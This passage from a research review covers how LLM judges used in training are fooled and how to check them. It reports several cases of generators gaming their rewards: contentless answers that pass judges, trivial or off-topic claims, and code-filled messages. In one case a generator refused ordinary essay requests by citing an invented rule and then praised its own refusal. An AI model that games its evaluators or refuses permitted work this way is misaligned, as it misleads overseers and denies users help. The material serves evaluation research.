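These falls of 4 to 15 points are probably too large, because the relevance check evidently removed many claims that belonged in the answer. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99 per cent of the claims the check had marked relevant but only 55 per cent of those it had marked irrelevant.

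### What FactGRPO's reward pays for

The main term of FactGRPO's reward can be written with precision P = S / T:

S / (1 + T) = P × T / (1 + T)

The reward grows with the number of claims, even at a fixed precision. Six supported claims out of ten give 6 / 11 = 0.55, and 12 out of 20 give 12 / 21 = 0.57. This incentive is weak once an answer has about ten claims. Trivial or irrelevant claims increase the reward much more because they also raise precision. Adding ten of them, all supported, to the first answer gives 16 / 21 = 0.76.

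FactGRPO's reward includes a term for relevance, but it adds at most 0.1, and only when a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained without this term wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. The main reward term was still 0.93. Another answer switched from Rangi Te Kanawa to the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

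With the full reward, 36 per cent of FactGRPO's biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. Amatya and colleagues describe this as the model exploiting its reward, but the share ranged from 36 to 46 per cent across the methods that answered at length, with FactGRPO at the bottom. In the first run, the average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718 over the 400 steps, and the rerun with the relevance term behaved much the same. The reward clearly gives credit for irrelevant claims, but these results don't show that training on it made the model write more of them. Training for the full published length might have that effect, and it might also produce real gains in accuracy that did not appear in the short run.

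### Giving more weight to important claims

Even after worthless claims are removed, the remaining claims still count equally. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking how many planets the solar system has. An answer that says nine and then correctly describes the planets can have high precision even though it gets the question wrong.

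An alternative, VITAL, has a language model label each claim as vital, somewhat important or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether it is true. It then calculates precision using only the vital claims. To detect omissions, it also measures what share of the vital facts in the source documents the answer contains.

Wanner and colleagues tested this on 6,733 questions. For each, GPT-4o wrote an answer and then made two altered copies, one without the most important fact and one with that fact wrong. The table gives the results for questions with a single correct answer.

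| Measure | Original (%) | Key fact missing (%) | Key fact wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision of vital claims | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Vital facts covered | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |

A wrong key fact lowered FActScore by 6 points and the precision of vital claims by 24 points. A missing fact leaves nothing to check, so it did not affect either precision score, but it reduced coverage by almost half. The last measure flags nearly all the answers with a wrong key fact, but it also flags 45 per cent of the originals, so a flag alone is weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

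VITAL helped much less with open-ended requests such as biographies, where a wrong key fact lowered the precision of vital claims by only 7 points and FActScore by 5. The language model had labelled about 11 of 29 claims as vital, so one error among them had little effect. It is also unclear whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation. Wanner and colleagues tried weighting claims by rank, but cautioned that claims seldom have such a strict order.

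VITAL's precision should exclude trivial claims because they are not vital. Repetition could still raise it, since VITAL has no step that removes duplicates. An answer that stated a true vital fact five times and a false one once would score 83 per cent, whereas CORE would count each claim once and give 50 per cent.

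## Checks that tell a better generator from a fooled judge

When a generator's score rises, it may be producing more true statements or more false ones that its judge accepts. Removing trivial claims doesn't show which is happening, because a judge still labels each remaining claim as true or false. The checks that can distinguish the two cases need anything from thousands of human ratings to a short list of test answers.

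### Blind human rating of the final outputs

The most direct check is to have people rate a random sample of the generator's final outputs, after all filtering and training. The rating is blind if the raters don't know which generator produced a statement or how the judge classified it. Researchers can mix statements from the old generator, the new one and human writers in random order.

If the human ratings rise along with the judge's score, the judge's errors can't explain the whole gain. Detecting a large difference takes few ratings. In an earlier example, two generators both had an acceptance rate of 78 per cent, but one wrote 80 true statements in 100 and the other wrote 60. A hundred ratings of each would show a gap of about 20 points, with a margin of error of 12 points. For a smaller difference, such as 90 versus 92 per cent true, it would take about 3,200 ratings of each generator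 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

An average rating, such as the workers' score for COMET, doesn't show which false statements the judge accepted. Raters who only say whether a statement is true will also approve trivial ones, so they need a separate question about relevance.

### Verdicts compared item by item

Comparing the judge's verdict with a human label on each statement reveals both the invalid statements it accepted and the valid ones it rejected. COMET's classifier accepted 1,143 of 1,200 tuples and rejected 57. Suppose, using invented labels, that people check a random 150 of the accepted tuples and all 57 rejected ones, and find 138 and 20 valid, respectively. Since 92 per cent of the accepted sample is valid, about 1,052 of the 1,143 accepted tuples should be.

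| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid according to people | 1,052 | 20 | 1,072 |
| Not valid according to people | 91 | 37 | 128 |
| All tuples | 1,143 | 57 | 1,200 |

The judge and the people agree on 1,089 tuples, or 90.75 per cent. As with the real votes, chance alone would produce most of this agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common measure on the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, corrects for this:

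kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.9525 × 0.893 + 0.0475 × 0.107 = 0.856, so kappa is (0.9075 − 0.856) / (1 − 0.856), or 0.36. The table also shows that the judge accepts 98 per cent of the valid tuples and 71 per cent of the invalid ones. Kappa alone doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, so a report also needs both error rates.

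A sample of ordinary outputs can miss a rare fault. If one output in 1,000 contains a pattern that the judge always accepts, a random sample of 207 outputs has an 81 per cent chance of not including it. Training could later make that pattern common.

### Estimating the true share from a human sample

The same labels give an estimate of the share of valid tuples:

(1,143 × 138/150 + 20) / 1,200 = 0.893

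This is a stratified estimate, which means that it treats the accepted and rejected tuples as separate groups and weights each by its size. All the sampling error comes from the accepted group, since people labelled every rejected tuple. The standard error is

(1,143 / 1,200) × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 150) = 0.021

or about 2 points.

Labelling the accepted and rejected groups took 207 ratings. Rating 207 tuples at random, without using the judge, would have given a standard error of √(0.893 × 0.107 / 207), which is also 0.021. The judge saves almost no labelling because an accepted tuple is only slightly more likely to be valid than a random one (92 per cent against 89 per cent). Even the best division of labels between the two groups would save only about a sixth of them.

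A judge that accepted 20 per cent of invalid tuples instead of 71 per cent would help much more. On a large collection, 207 well-divided labels would then give a standard error of 1.2 points, while rating tuples at random would take about 640 labels to reach the same error.

When the labels come from a separate set of outputs, researchers can use them to measure the judge's error rates and then correct its score on new outputs with Rogan and Gladen's formula from the COMET calculation. With q for the acceptance rate and π for the true share, it is

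π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The rates from the table give (0.9525 − 0.7119) / (0.9813 − 0.7119) = 0.893, as before. The formula removes the false acceptances the judge would produce anyway, then rescales what is left.

This rescaling magnifies errors. TPR − FPR is only 0.27 here, so a mistake of one point in q changes the estimate by 3.7 points. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as

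[q(1 − q)/n + π² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − π)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

where n is the number of judged outputs, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of true and false outputs in the labelled set. Judging more outputs shrinks only the first term. In simulations with a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 30 per cent, they used 1,000 judged and 200 labelled outputs. Intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true share, except at a few values. The corrected intervals contained it about 95 per cent of the time.

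Lee and colleagues also worked out when this method beats using the same number of labels on random outputs. If the judge recognises true and false outputs equally well, it must be right more than about 85 per cent of the time, even if judging is free and unlimited. With a judge that is right 90 per cent of the time, the method does better only when between about 17 and 83 per cent of the outputs are true. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

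Prediction-powered inference uses the labels differently. It starts from the human result and lets the judge adjust it:

estimate = valid share in the human sample + λ × (acceptance rate on all outputs − acceptance rate on the human sample)

Suppose people rate 200 random tuples and find 88 per cent valid, and the judge accepts 93 per cent of those 200 but 95.25 per cent of the full set. The sample has a larger share of rejected tuples than the full set, so its valid share is probably a little low. The best λ is roughly the valid share among accepted tuples minus the valid share among rejected ones, here 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57. The corrected estimate is 88 + 0.57 × 2.25, or 89.3 per cent. If the judge were useless, λ would be near zero and the estimate would stay at about 88 per cent.

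The method helps little when the judge often disagrees with people. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots and found that the model's choice matched the human preference 68 per cent of the time. It therefore trains a classifier to predict where the judge and the human will agree, and uses it to filter the judge's labels.

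### Why the error rates need measuring again

A judge's error rates hold only for the kind of output they were measured on. Suppose the judge with a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 30 per cent accepts 78 per cent of a generator's statements after training, up from 66 per cent before. With the old rates, the estimated share of true statements is (0.78 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 80 per cent, up from 60. But if the generator has learned to write false statements that the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time, the correct calculation is (0.78 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.6), which is still 60 per cent. Correcting with the old rates therefore shows a 20-point gain where there was none, a larger error than the 12-point rise in the raw score.

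Real error rates can change this much. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of judges used in training, describes a verifier that worked without reference answers. It rejected 68 per cent of the wrong answers from weaker generators but only 17 per cent of those from stronger ones, so its false positive rate rose from 32 to 83 per cent. If its true positive rate had stayed at 90 per cent, TPR − FPR would have fallen from 0.58 to 0.07, and the correction would have multiplied any error in the acceptance rate by 14.

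Sharing one pair of rates between two generators carries the same risk. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics questions, where Gemma was ahead by 0.3 percentage points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these results:

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen (points) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −4.6 | −7.8 to −1.6 |
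| Correction with shared error rates | −8.9 | −15.6 to −3.0 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −3.7 | −17.6 to 8.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.9 | −8.4 to 5.9 |

The shared correction made the comparison worse, even though the judge's measured quality did not differ clearly between the two models. Separate rates avoided a confident mistake but left a wide interval, which ran from −63.5 to 52.8 points in the biology comparison described earlier.

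Each round of optimisation in effect produces a new generator, so researchers need new labels on its outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends publishing both error rates for every model, with intervals, and drawing weaker conclusions when they look poor.

### When the raters are wrong

All these estimates treat human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues state this assumption openly and leave disagreement among raters to later work.

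People can quickly reject an answer with no content, but a fluent falsehood is much harder to spot. The claim that Vatican City is a member of UNESCO, one of the plausible false facts in *CoDEx*, can sound right to someone who doesn't look it up. Raters who work quickly and without sources will tend to accept such claims. If raters recognise every true tuple but also accept half of the false ones, the correction formula lowers the estimate from 89.3 per cent to (0.893 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 78.6 per cent. Rating more tuples would shrink the standard error but leave this bias unchanged.

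Optimisation may increase the bias. If a judge has learned its raters' mistakes, as West and colleagues' critic may have, a generator trained against it could learn to write more of the false statements that such raters accept. Blind rating doesn't prevent this, because the raters' mistakes don't depend on knowing who wrote the statement.

Researchers can measure the problem by mixing fluent statements they know are false into the rating task. They can also give raters sources and enough time to use them, or hire experts. But even carefully prepared labels contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found annotation errors in 62 per cent of a sample of questions paired with database queries.

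### Copies removed and results split by novelty

A generator can get a high score by repeating its training data, especially if the judge learned from the same data. Removing the copies rules out this explanation and can change a comparison. COMET's classifier score was 6 points higher than the score of a version without pre-training, which copied more of its tuples from the training data. If the classifier accepted every copy, it accepted 92 per cent of COMET's new tuples and 70 per cent of the other version's, a lead of 22 points.

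A search for exact copies misses minor rewordings, so researchers can also group the outputs by their distance from the nearest training statement. If the judge's score stays high for the most novel outputs while the human score falls, the judge is probably accepting unfamiliar false statements. A fall in both scores suggests that the generator does worse on new material.

The judge's score alone can't distinguish these cases, so every group needs human labels. Splitting 207 labels into thirds leaves 69 per group and a margin of error of about 7 points. The distance measure can also treat a synonym as new and miss a small change that reverses the meaning. Finally, the check can't detect a judge that is equally lenient towards familiar and unfamiliar statements.

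### Test answers known to be empty or wrong

Researchers can test a judge by giving it answers it should reject. They don't need human ratings for this, because they already know the right verdict.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, began such tests after a training run collapsed. Their generator had stopped solving problems and was writing only short phrases that would normally introduce a solution, and the judge marked these as correct. The researchers then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, giving each judge the question, a reference answer and one of ten contentless answers, some of which were single punctuation marks. The table shows, for some of the judges, how often they accepted these answers and how well they agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers.

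| Judge | Kappa with people | Contentless answers accepted, average (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.88 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B trained as a judge | 0.91 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Same training plus contentless examples | 0.90 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

A judge that agreed well with people could still be fooled. Qwen2.5 72B agreed with them better than the related 7B model did but accepted contentless answers five times as often. The 500 ordinary answers used to measure agreement presumably included few or no contentless ones, so kappa could not reflect this fault.

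Zhao and colleagues built the most robust judge in the table by adding 20,000 negative examples to an existing set of 160,000 judged answers. Each added example was the first sentence of a model's solution, which usually announces a plan without carrying it out. None was identical to a test answer. The judge's agreement with people barely changed. Most of the improvement over the untrained 7B model came from the ordinary judging examples, but the added ones greatly reduced the worst case.

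Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was unreliable, lowering average acceptance for Qwen2.5 72B from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent but raising it for the 7B model from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent. Hiding the question from the judge helped more. For the 72B model, it reduced acceptance on school arithmetic from 87.6 per cent to zero. Acceptance fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to make sense of an answer.

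Newer judges do better on known patterns. Lyu and colleagues gave 14 contentless answers to Qwen3.6 35B, an open model released in 2026, and it accepted essentially only one. But passing a fixed list doesn't rule out other weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used each judge's own output probabilities to search for such weaknesses. The search raised false positive rates above 90 per cent for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. They treat this as an upper bound because additions that a generator might realistically write had less effect, at most 58 per cent.

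A judge can also pass a test made up only of wrong answers by rejecting too much. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 current models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. On one type of task, the checkers written by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected every attack but accepted only 23 per cent of the valid solutions. Every test of wrong answers therefore needs a matching set of right ones.

Plausible errors make a harder test than contentless answers. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) tested judges on mathematical models, some of them deliberately broken. A Qwen judge caught 87 per cent of the broken models but also rejected 53 per cent of the sound ones. A majority vote over five verdicts from DeepSeek V4 Flash caught 93 per cent of the broken models and rejected 12 per cent of the sound ones. Many of the wrong rejections were made because the mathematical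 model did not require whole numbers, although the problem had no such requirement.

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) used altered answers to test the verifier for a benchmark of AI agents. The agents carry out tasks in simulated phone apps, and the verifier compares every action that changes something with a list of required actions. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent answered, and a language model judges the wording of messages. The researchers altered correct lists of actions in ways they knew would either preserve or break the solution, then checked whether the verifier accepted the versions that still worked and rejected the broken ones.

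Froger and colleagues point out that these tests catch only the faults that someone anticipated, and that altered solutions may not resemble what agents really do. They therefore also labelled 450 real runs by hand. The verifier agreed with 98 per cent of the labels, and 99 per cent of the runs it accepted were successful. When a language model judged whole runs from the same criteria, it agreed with 72 per cent of the labels, and only 53 per cent of the runs it accepted were successful.

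On search tasks, where only the final message counts, an agent rewarded by an early version of the verifier learned to fill that message with increasingly complicated code. The message contained no answer, but the language model accepted it. Adding a check on the message's style stopped this.

Another check is to reword a generator's real answers without changing their meaning. Their scores should stay about the same. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a generator trained against a judge of reasoning steps lost 43 per cent of its gain in reward after such rewording, so a large part of the gain had come from style.

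### A second judge

A second judge that wasn't used in training can expose faults specific to the training judge. If the training judge's score rises while the second judge's score falls, the generator has probably learned to exploit the training judge. If both scores rise, that is weaker evidence that the generator has improved, because both judges may accept the same false outputs.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed both outcomes in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, then trained generators against the smaller judges and had gpt-oss-120b score the generators' answers.

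When the smaller judge scored outputs without reasoning, the generators trained with it usually reached its maximum score of 9. Their scores from a second judge, gpt-oss-120b, eventually dropped sharply, which showed that they were fooling the smaller judge. Training with a larger judge only delayed the drop.

Other training judges had learned to write out their reasoning before scoring by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Generators trained against the 4B and 8B versions earned rising scores from both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b. But when the researchers read the outputs of a Llama 3.1 8B generator, they found it was refusing ordinary requests. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it cited an invented rule against writing essays and then praised its own refusal. All 100 outputs they inspected followed this strategy. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn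 against it did not help.

The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, although that judge compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a standard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the generator's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time. A generator trained against a judge that compared pairs scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on difficult requests, compared with 78.6 and 60.6 per cent for GPT-4.1's own answers.

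Whether generators learned to fool gpt-oss-120b depended on how their training judge had been trained. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without showing them gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The 4B version agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well as the judge that had been shown the reasoning, at 85.1 compared with 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Yet generators trained against the judges that hadn't been shown it fooled only their training judge, and gpt-oss-120b gave their outputs low scores. The outputs that fooled gpt-oss-120b came from generators trained against a close imitation of it.

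A useful second judge should therefore have different training data and no such link to the first. Even that may not be enough, since GPT-4.1 accepted the outputs although nothing in the study indicates that it had helped to train the smaller judges. GPT-4.1 does share a developer with gpt-oss-120b, so another company's model might not have accepted them. The effect also depends on the generator, since generators that started from two Qwen models did not do as well on Arena-Hard.

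Smaller overlaps between judges are common. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), two language-model judges accepted 42 false claims that contradicted known facts. A separate second check would have stopped 62 per cent of these 42, compared with 77 per cent of all false claims that contradicted known facts. The sample is small, but it suggests that claims that fool one check are somewhat more likely to pass another. Combining the two checks still helped in every setting.

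### A hidden reference check during training

A hidden reference check measures true quality throughout training but never affects the reward. The generator can't learn to satisfy it directly, so a growing gap between the reward and the hidden result is an early sign of exploitation. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of logic problems in which this gap appeared at around step 250 and reached 3.5 out of 10 by step 500. In another study, faulty program tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on separate problems changed by only 0.2.

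Lyu and colleagues used a program that compares the generator's final answer with the known one. They first checked the program by labelling 200 answers by hand without seeing its verdicts. It matched 195 of the labels. In the other five cases, the answer was correct but the generator had not put it where the program looked. They also trained a generator against a deliberately faulty judge to confirm that their monitoring could detect exploitation. The exploitation began at step 150.

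One clean run doesn't prove that a judge is safe. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which five of ten runs with the same judge collapsed. The reference can also be wrong. When researchers extended a set of program tests, the old tests accepted 15 per cent of the programs that the new ones rejected, but closer inspection showed that only about half of that 15 per cent were faulty.

No program can supply the right answer for commonsense statements, so the hidden check has to be a new sample of human ratings at each stage of training. If researchers also use those ratings to choose which version of the generator to keep, they need a further sample to evaluate the chosen version.
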